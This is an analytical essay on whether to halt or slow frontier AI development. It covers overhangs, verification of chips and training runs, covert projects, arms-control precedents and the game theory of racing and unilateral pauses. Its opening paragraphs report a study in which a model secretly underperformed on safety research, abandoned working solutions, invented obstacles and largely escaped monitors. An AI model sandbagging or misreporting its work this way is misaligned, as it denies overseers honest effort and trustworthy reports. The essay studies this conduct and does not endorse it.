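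An AI that is capable of doing safety research may still not do its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when the work was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

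This result shows that people can, without realizing it, get much less safety research from an AI than it is able to do. Safety work is especially vulnerable to this because much of it is hard to check. The result doesn't show that the model was trying to prevent people from making AI safe. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the drop, but it was associated with ethical doubts, and many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, which OpenAI thinks the model could reasonably have refused openly.

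An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. Advocates of slow development can argue that researchers would not have discovered the problem without the newer model, and advocates of a halt can reply that without that model there would have been no problem to discover. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a concern of Anthropic's that makes the case for a halt more serious. If AI systems build their own successors, occasional misalignment could accumulate over generations, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control.

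Evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that a halt would leave safety research to a few people working by hand. Researchers could use existing AI to run many well-defined experiments if the halt let them keep the best models and enough chips to run them. People would still have to choose most of the problems and check the answers. Slow development would probably produce better AI assistants, but these would also speed up capabilities research.

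### Smarter people and better institutions

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, and have those people work on alignment. They think even today's best researchers aren't clever enough to solve it. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to make the enhancement work, then create the enhanced people, who would still have to do the alignment research with slow biological brains.

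Whole brain emulation could remove that last limit. It means copying the relevant structure of a human brain into a computer accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. People could then run many copies at high speed. Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. More researchers and help from AI could speed it up, but he still expects AI systems that are capable alignment researchers to arrive first.

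Enhanced people could also make things worse. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author asks what would happen if "superbabies" grew up and raced to build superintelligence even faster. A critic suggested raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, which the author thinks is very unlikely even 60 years from now. The critic replies that a population three standard deviations less intelligent than ours would never have noticed the danger from AI, so a smarter one might see options that we can't. The critic also compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk or tired.

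The critic's argument is a good reason to want wiser people in charge, but they would still take just as long to arrive. At today's death rate, about 14 percent of people would die during a 20-year wait. The share would be higher among people alive now, because they would be aging during the wait. Enhancement is therefore mainly a reason for a very long halt, and it is a reason mostly for people who expect ordinary alignment research to fail.

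Better institutions might take less time to build. *AI 2040* mentions better public understanding, monitoring that protects privacy, and rules that make developers prove their systems are safe, none of which requires a more capable model. Amodei also counts time for public debate as a benefit of pacing. But governments could also make these changes during a slowdown, so they are a reason to prefer a halt only if development would otherwise move too fast for governments to make them in time.

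### How much time does an overhang take back?

A halt does not always end in the sudden jump that an overhang makes possible. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can catch up most of the way to where it would have been.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If research on methods continued at that speed during a two-year halt in training, developers would need only an eighth as much computation for the same performance at the end. If they also had twice as many chips, their first training run could achieve what would have taken 16 times the computation available before the halt. The estimate's 95 percent range is 5 to 14 months, so the computation needed after two years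 could be anywhere from about a third to a twenty-eighth of the original amount.

Methods would probably improve more slowly than this, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion guesses that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If the halt prevented all of that progress, two years of research on methods would cut the required computation by only about 19 percent. Secret research would add to the overhang.

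The following rule shows whether the halt still gains time for safety. Let *f* be the share of the delay that developers later win back, and *q* the value of a year of safety research near the end compared with a year during the halt. A halt of *T* years adds *T* years of research and takes away *f* × *T* of the later years, so it helps if

*f* × *q* < 1

Suppose developers make up one year of a two-year halt by progressing faster afterwards, so that researchers gain two years during the halt but lose one later. If the later year is worth the same as a year of the halt, researchers are still one year ahead. If it is worth twice as much, they gain nothing, and if it is worth three times as much, the halt leaves them worse off. Bostrom's windfall matters so much because an overhang does the most damage when it shortens the period in which researchers could have learned the most.

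A halt would allow more time for research, but Bostrom points out that people would also miss the chance to adapt to the intermediate systems it skipped. In his most extreme case, the halt lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody can control it.

Governments can reduce the overhang by lifting a halt in steps, with a safety check before each one, but not if the agreement collapses. Limiting chip production would help even after a collapse, but the 2025 draft would let factories keep making AI chips under monitoring.

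Slow development also creates an overhang. *AI 2040* holds back better algorithms while allowing large increases in computing power, so if its deal broke down, developers would have many more chips and strong reasons to look for those algorithms. One participant in the discussion prefers to restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But if chips and algorithmic research are the same in both cases, the overhang is larger under a halt, because developers can't use the accumulated resources to train better models until it ends.

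## Could a halt or an agreement be verified, and how long would it last?

A halt gains time only while nobody is secretly training the next model, and a slowdown works only while everyone keeps to the agreed pace. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to comply, so each would want to inspect the other's chips and laboratories while protecting its own secrets.

### What inspectors would have to see

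To verify a halt, inspectors would have to find the chips and the data centres that hold them, make sure nobody was using them for a large training run, and check that researchers weren't developing better methods. A halt is easiest to verify if everybody switches the chips off, because a data centre that draws no power isn't training anything. But most proposals let people keep using finished models. The same chips can train a model or run one, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart.

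Paced development requires all of that. Because the agreement would allow some training, inspectors would also have to check that each run was the one the developer had declared, and that nobody was using permitted AI systems for forbidden research. Someone would have to judge whether each new model was safe enough to approve, whereas a halt postpones that judgement until people want to lift the halt.

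### Finding the chips

A chip register lists every advanced AI chip with its owner and location. It is practical because only a few companies can design the chips and only a few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's sympathetic account of *AI 2040*, explains how a register might work. The United States and China would order the chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. They would trace chips already in use through the makers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

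The remaining 1.5 percent is still a lot of computing power. *AI 2040* assumes that the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, so 3 million would be missing. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the 2025 draft treaty, that many chips would exceed the treaty's training limit in about half an hour. A register this good could support a slowdown in which legal projects have hundreds of times as many chips as the covert one, but it would not be enough to enforce a very low limit. Halting earlier would help because fewer chips would exist to go missing.

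Site inspection is the most familiar tool, since arms inspectors have done similar work for decades. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing takes place in large data centres that governments could declare. Inspectors can count the chips there and compare the total with the register. But they can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it, and they can't inspect sites they don't know about. Someone also has to decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, as an essay from Algorism points out.

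### Checking what the chips are doing

During training, chips constantly send one another corrections to the model's weights, while chips running a chatbot mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore block training but still allow chatbots by removing the fast cables between racks and limiting how much data the remaining ones carry. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full set of corrections, and a training run normally needs many thousands of sets. Some newer training methods could get around this limit because they compress the corrections and send them only occasionally, but nobody knows how well those methods would work on a frontier model.

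Inspectors could also wipe each rack's memory periodically to destroy any unfinished training runs. In an early test, engineers at Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

Another method is to record what goes into and out of the data centre and rerun a random sample of the work on separate machines. If the declared program doesn't reproduce the recorded output, the chips were doing something else. The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun one task in a thousand, someone who runs 1,000 forbidden tasks has a 37 percent chance of going undetected, and someone who runs 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. As long as the rules limit the size of each task, a large training run would be very hard to hide.

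Rerunning a developer's work exposes its code and its customers' questions to the inspectors' machines. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid this, because it shows mathematically that a computation ran as declared but doesn't reveal its contents. In an experiment with tiny models, producing such a proof took more than a million times as much computing as the original task. But if inspectors demanded a proof for only one task in a billion, the proofs would add about a tenth of a percent to the total computing.

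According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the cost of each new data centre would rise by perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent. Some work on converting existing data centres has begun, according to a list of suggested further work on *Plan A*, the project's recommended deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is much less hopeful and points to the project's own assessment, which lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Both accounts could be right if the technology needs only a year or two of serious work but few people have started on it.

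These methods are also better at catching forbidden training than at checking permitted training. A limit on cables doesn't help at a site where the developer is allowed to train. Inspectors there would need to see the code, the data and the results, which developers most want to keep secret.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, could examine some of that material. Companies already admit a few evaluators, but on their own terms. A member of METR's staff describes the limits in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail, but it could ask whether any models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four said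 they did not use such designs. Lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the information.

Evaluators on these terms can catch a company breaking a rule if they know to ask about it. They are much less likely to discover a danger nobody has thought of, and they depend on the company to answer honestly.

*AI 2040* proposes replacing these negotiations with "total research transparency". Everyone could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers can see, except customers' data and the model's weights, and outsiders could run the same experiments. The METR evaluator thinks checking compliance would then be almost trivial. Researchers at rival companies could look for violations and would have the knowledge and motive to report them. The evaluator also thinks this transparency would be very hard to achieve, because companies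 would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

Without that openness, an international body would struggle to approve new models. A national regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets. But if some of the international body's staff were Chinese, or might secretly work for China, Carlsmith expects the United States would assume American methods had leaked immediately. Any covert Chinese project could then use them. A halt avoids this problem as long as nobody asks for approval to train a new model.

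Whistleblowers can reveal what monitoring equipment would miss, such as a hidden site or an order to falsify records. Governments could set up reporting channels quickly, but an employee in a country that punishes leaks may have nobody safe to tell. Inspectors can't yet count on lie detectors, but the AI Futures Project hopes that reliable ones will eventually help, and wants people to develop them openly so that no single government controls them.

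### Why research is harder to police

Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most forbidden AI research within its own borders, as governments already do with research on biological and chemical weapons. Policing research between rival countries is much harder. The United States might be able to confirm that China was building no new data centres, but a team looking for better AI methods needs no unusual building or equipment. Tracking chips would help, because the team would need them to test its ideas, but it could use chips that inspectors had missed. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out every such team much scarier than that needed to track chips.

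As methods improve, hidden chips also become more powerful. Suppose a covert project has a share *s* of the computing that permitted developers use today, and better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by *g* every year. The project reaches today's level after

*t* = ln(1/*s*)/ln(*g*)

years. If *s* is one thirtieth and *g* is 3, this takes 3.1 years. The threefold rate is an assumption, close to the 2.8 a year implied by the 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites. AI-led research may have raised the rate since then, while a halt that prevented large experiments would lower it.

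| Covert project's share of today's computing | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| One thirtieth | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| One hundredth | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

Reducing the hidden share of computing power from a tenth to a hundredth would only double how long a halt or agreement lasts, while slowing the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would multiply it by 2.7. But slowing that improvement means restricting research, which is the hardest activity for inspectors to detect.

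A fixed limit on chips would weaken at the same rate. Carlsmith suggests designing the limits to tighten over time, but they can tighten only so far. To offset threefold progress a year, the 2025 draft's allowance of 16 chips in an undeclared cluster would have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

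A covert project would take longer to catch up under a slowdown than under a halt, because legal developers would keep advancing. If they double their effective computing each year and the covert project triples its own, a project that starts with one thirtieth of theirs needs 8.4 years to catch up, compared with 3.1 if they had halted. An AI Futures Project author makes a similar point about power. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage over a large legal industry, but it might give a considerable one if everybody else had stopped. The drawback of a slowdown is that legal developers get closer to dangerous capabilities themselves.

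People also disagree about whether research should be published. A commenter in a discussion with the AI Futures Project wants governments to restrict the spread of new methods, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons, and notes that Google gave away the transformer design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later depended. The AI Futures Project replies that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asks what would happen if Chinese officials worked in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it secretly. Publishing makes violations easier to spot but also helps covert projects, while secrecy would mainly hold back projects that governments don't run.

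### How likely is a covert project to succeed?

The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It assumes that the covert project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, that it would struggle to stay hidden, and that monitoring would prevent it from using the best legal AI systems for its research. Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

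That is much longer than the three years in the example above, although the share of computing is the same. A project with one thirtieth of the computing would need ten years to match the level before the deal only if its methods improved by no more than about 40 percent a year. If top-expert AI were well beyond that level, the methods could improve somewhat faster and the project would still need ten years to reach it. So the 10 percent estimate depends heavily on the deal slowing research and keeping new methods from the covert team. If methods leaked or kept improving threefold a year, the danger would come much sooner.

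A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks a covert project is much more likely than 10 percent, because signing the deal and cheating would benefit China even if the project failed. The deal would still have slowed America down. This is a good reason to expect China to try, but it is less relevant to the 10 percent figure, which is the chance that such a project would succeed undetected.

A sudden breakthrough is a more serious worry, because a far more efficient way to train AI might make a thirtieth of the computing power enough. A member of the project replies that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, so such breakthroughs are probably rare. But AI systems now help search for them. *AI 2040*'s default forecast, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, puts only two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence, so governments that discovered a successful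 project late would have little time to stop it.

The 10 percent estimate is best read as a considered guess. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis a lot.

### Three arms agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Strict verification is therefore uncommon, but these figures don't measure how often it fails.

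The START treaties are the most encouraging precedent. From the 1990s they limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. But Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

A missile is large, has no everyday civilian use and is no more destructive ten years after inspectors count it, whereas AI chips have countless civilian uses and can do more each year as methods improve. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap (NIPP, 2026). It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and thinks the contest is over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. This is a strong objection to capping AI capability directly, but a weaker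 one to a register of chips, because chips and factories are physical and inspectors can count them.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries were suspicious, but the convention provided no inspectors. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet the West learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Wan and colleagues note that major powers still blocked a verification plan in 2001.

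A covert AI project could hide behind legal work in the same way, and its employees might stay silent for just as long. It would be easier to find than a weapons laboratory, which fits inside a drug factory, because frontier AI currently needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. It becomes harder to find as better methods reduce those needs.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed for a different reason. It had unusually intrusive inspections, and the inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States withdrew in 2018 anyway, because a new president thought the terms were bad. Friedman argues more generally that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement but doesn't make the country want to stay in it. Leaders, technology and the balance of power change, so a deal that suited both sides when they signed it may not suit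 them five years later.

### How long would it last?

The AI Futures Project usually puts the chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at "about 50 percent", though Friedman reports its estimate as roughly 48 percent. Any such figure involves a lot of judgement, because there are few comparable agreements and their lifetimes range from about two years for the Iran deal to about thirty for START.

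If the risk were the same every year, 48 percent over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year. At that rate, the deal would have an 82 percent chance of lasting three years, 52 percent of lasting ten and 27 percent of lasting twenty. A real agreement would probably be most fragile at particular moments, such as a change of president or a war. Still, the calculation shows that a halt is much harder to keep going for decades than for a few years.

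The AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown would be less durable than its own plan for a slowdown. Even a well-implemented shutdown, it says in passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. A slowdown gives its members new AI systems to use and share, so they have more to lose by leaving. But a shutdown has simpler rules and gives members fewer occasions to disagree about what to approve.

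*AI 2040* describes such a dispute. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives way. A critic debating the AI Futures Project objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replies that governments could handle them case by case, and that even this would be a significant improvement on the race.

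To discourage either side from leaving, the plan puts new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed. Friedman fears that this would encourage each country to strike first in a crisis. Friedman adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the warning that an AI project had become dangerous would probably come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Governments might then destroy data centres over a false alarm, or wait too long when the danger was real.

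Carlsmith thinks a large and committed coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He doubts that it could maintain this for decades, mainly because of hidden research. He considers the first few years the most valuable for alignment research.

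## What happens if one developer or country stops first?

Even a coalition that could hold for a few years needs someone to start it. One developer or country could stop alone in the hope that others would follow, or because it no longer wanted to take part. Whether this would make anyone safer would depend mostly on how its rivals responded.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

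A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But with *n* equal teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds to the danger, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

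*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
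|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity. The danger falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, information increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If every team has full information, the best team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of *Δ* over the second team and enmity *e*, it chooses a level of precautions *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.25 takes a quarter of the possible precautions.

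This weakens the case for asking companies to publish their capabilities, as OpenAI has begun to do with perplexity. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement. They suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing on precautions that no team would take alone.

The model offers some support for stopping alone, because a team that drops out leaves fewer competitors. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and no information, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 percent. However, all the teams choose their precautions by the same rule, so the model can't show what happens when an unusually careful one leaves. Teams also can't pause and then rejoin the race, the option people argued about most in late 2026.

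### Would a rival follow?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to pause if the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. When both sides are racing, an outside observer can't tell from their behavior which game they are in.

Suppose a developer values the outcomes like this:

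| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because pausing together (4) is better than racing alone (3). If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when

4*p* > 2 + *p*

or when *p* is above 2/3. A developer who thinks the rival is as likely to pause as not should therefore race, even though both of them want a joint pause.

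Now suppose that the developer can resume in time to get 1.5 instead of 0 if the rival keeps racing. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1/3, half the confidence the developer needed when it could not resume.

Both thresholds treat the rival's choice as fixed, but a public pause might influence it. If the rival would certainly race unless someone else stopped first, racing is worth only 2. The thresholds then fall to 1/2 without the option to resume and 1/5 with it.

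Being able to resume matters even more in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival would get 5 by racing alone and 4 by joining the pause. It has no reason to join if the first developer will stay paused regardless. But if the first developer will soon resume unless the rival joins, the rival can race alone only briefly. If that brief advantage is worth 3, the rival does better by joining.

*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The report assumes something like an assurance game. It considers world leaders who would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would catch cheating reasonably soon. The group concludes that such leaders could sustain a pause for at least a decade. Factories would stop making chips that can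 train frontier models and instead make chips that are only practical for running approved models. Over time, the new chips would replace most or all of the old ones.

A country that had replaced its training chips couldn't quickly return to the race, so its rivals would have good reason to trust it. But going first this way would be very risky, because the country would give up the option to resume, which otherwise limits the harm of pausing alone. Replacing chips is much better suited to countries that have already agreed to stop.

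There is little evidence about which game the United States and China are playing. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls China's likely response unclear but suggests China is more security-minded about AI than the United States, citing a speech in which Xi Jinping said AI must be "secure and controllable". A government can want firm control over its own AI and still want to be first, so the speech is weak evidence on this question.

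Anthropic has been wary of slowing down first. In June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company wanted developers to have a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. But it warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going. This corresponds to the zero in the table above, with the added worry that the world, as well as the company, would be worse off.

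### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander used to complain that people confused a unilateral pause with a coordinated one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he imagined an opponent who keeps asking what happens if China races ahead, however often the supporter explains that China would pause too. He later wrote in the blog's *Open Thread 427* that the real debate had mostly not got past this mistake.

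By late 2026, some people really were calling for companies and countries to stop alone, and Alexander wrote "Against SURA" to oppose them. His target is the demand to stop unilaterally and raise awareness with no plan for what to do if the race continues. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, the global pause that Alexander supports probably won't happen, so much of the remaining hope lies in a fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, divides the fallback into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

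1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it just before the other companies catch up.

A call to stop mostly persuades people who already take the danger seriously. If only the careful companies stop, they lose the lead that the fallback depends on. Alexander also thinks such calls make a global pause less likely. He thinks they make sense only for people who accept some combination of these claims: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing to superintelligence is wrong regardless of the consequences; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help win support for a pause.

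Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is unlikely and considers this Alexander's strongest point. The main disagreement is about how much one plan damages the other. If every careful company stopped for good, the fallback plan would no longer be possible, but a few more people calling for a stop would not rule it out. Mowshowitz expects reasonable calls for a stop to help even the fallback on balance, though extreme ones could harm it.

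This reply works better for individuals than for companies. An engineer who resigns and explains why barely reduces a company's lead and may get a lot of attention. There are so few frontier companies that if one stopped, it could remove a large part of the lead.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* adds that much more money seems to go into making a race turn out well than into stopping it, so an extra person might achieve more by trying to stop it, even if they had more hope in the other plan. That is a good reason for people to divide the work, but one commenter on the post points out that the plans would still conflict. People who rely on the careful companies to win have a reason to want them to go faster, which leaves less time for the diplomacy and public persuasion that a global pause needs.

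### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves staff to alignment research and products instead of laying them off. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

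This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company doesn't permanently give up its lead. Keeping its staff and selling products also helps it restart quickly, which raised the payoff from 0 to 1.5 in the earlier example. It can still lose some of its lead while it waits to see what its rivals do.

Irving argues that pausing first also has an advantage over waiting for a deal. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition. A joint pause needs a definition that fits everyone from the start.

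Irving does not think a company would be more willing to promise to pause if others did than to simply pause, because the promise commits it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do. This is a good point, but it also applies to Irving's proposal, since somebody has to decide whether a competitor that has cancelled one training run but kept its researchers at work has really paused. Announcing a resumption date in advance would at least make the default clear, although the company might then resume just as talks were making progress.

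*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

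Anthropic recently tried a very small pause of its own. On 30 November, Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and says no safety or security incident caused it. A commenter on that post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

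Lifland thinks the delay helps much less. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working on everything else.

Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day *waiting period*, during which it won't use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid AI-led progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

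These estimates are rough and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Anthropic's delay was also meant to improve safety and security, not only to hold capabilities back. Still, the estimates suggest that which work a company stops matters more than how long it stops. Irving leaves open whether a pause should cover smaller experiments. If it excludes them, the company will keep most of its lead but gain little time, and rivals may not see much of a sacrifice to imitate.

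### Does it matter who wins?

Buterin's main objection to the fallback would apply even if the careful companies had a large lead. He argues that in most conflicts both sides believe they are right, so if every developer that trusts itself speeds up to beat the others, everyone races. He thinks Alexander's plan is kinder in tone than the nationalist case for beating China but amounts to the same thing in practice.

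Buterin also uses one of Alexander's old essays to argue against him. In it, Alexander praised logical debate because it favours people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks racing to build powerful AI is more like violence in this respect, and that Alexander has moved from seeking a large coalition to backing a small one.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply that he does prefer bargaining. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but if bargaining fails, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender. He considers war evil, yet he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or tell good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give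 up its nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

These comparisons fit a permanent stop better than they fit the pause Irving describes, which is more like offering a temporary ceasefire. They also don't fully resolve Buterin's worry, because a Chinese company that distrusts the Americans could use the same comparisons to justify racing.

Pace thinks they are the wrong comparisons and offers alternatives. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff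 are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

Ukraine's victory wouldn't endanger everyone on Earth, whereas a careful AI company might cause a catastrophe by winning. How much this matters depends on how much safer the careful company really is. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if it wins, *b* the risk if somebody else does, and *w* its chance of winning if it stays in the race. If it drops out, somebody else wins, but the risk may fall by *d* because the race slows down or others follow. Dropping out is better when

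*d* > *w* × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose the company has an even chance of winning. If the risk is 20 percent when it wins and 40 percent when a rival does, dropping out has to make the rivals' race at least 10 percentage points safer to avoid raising the overall risk. If the risks are 90 and 95 percent, 2.5 points are enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race therefore need a much smaller safety gain to justify stopping, which is why Alexander lists that belief among the claims his opponents need to make their case. Someone who accepts a strict duty not to build dangerous AI would reject the calculation.

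### How much lead is there to spend?

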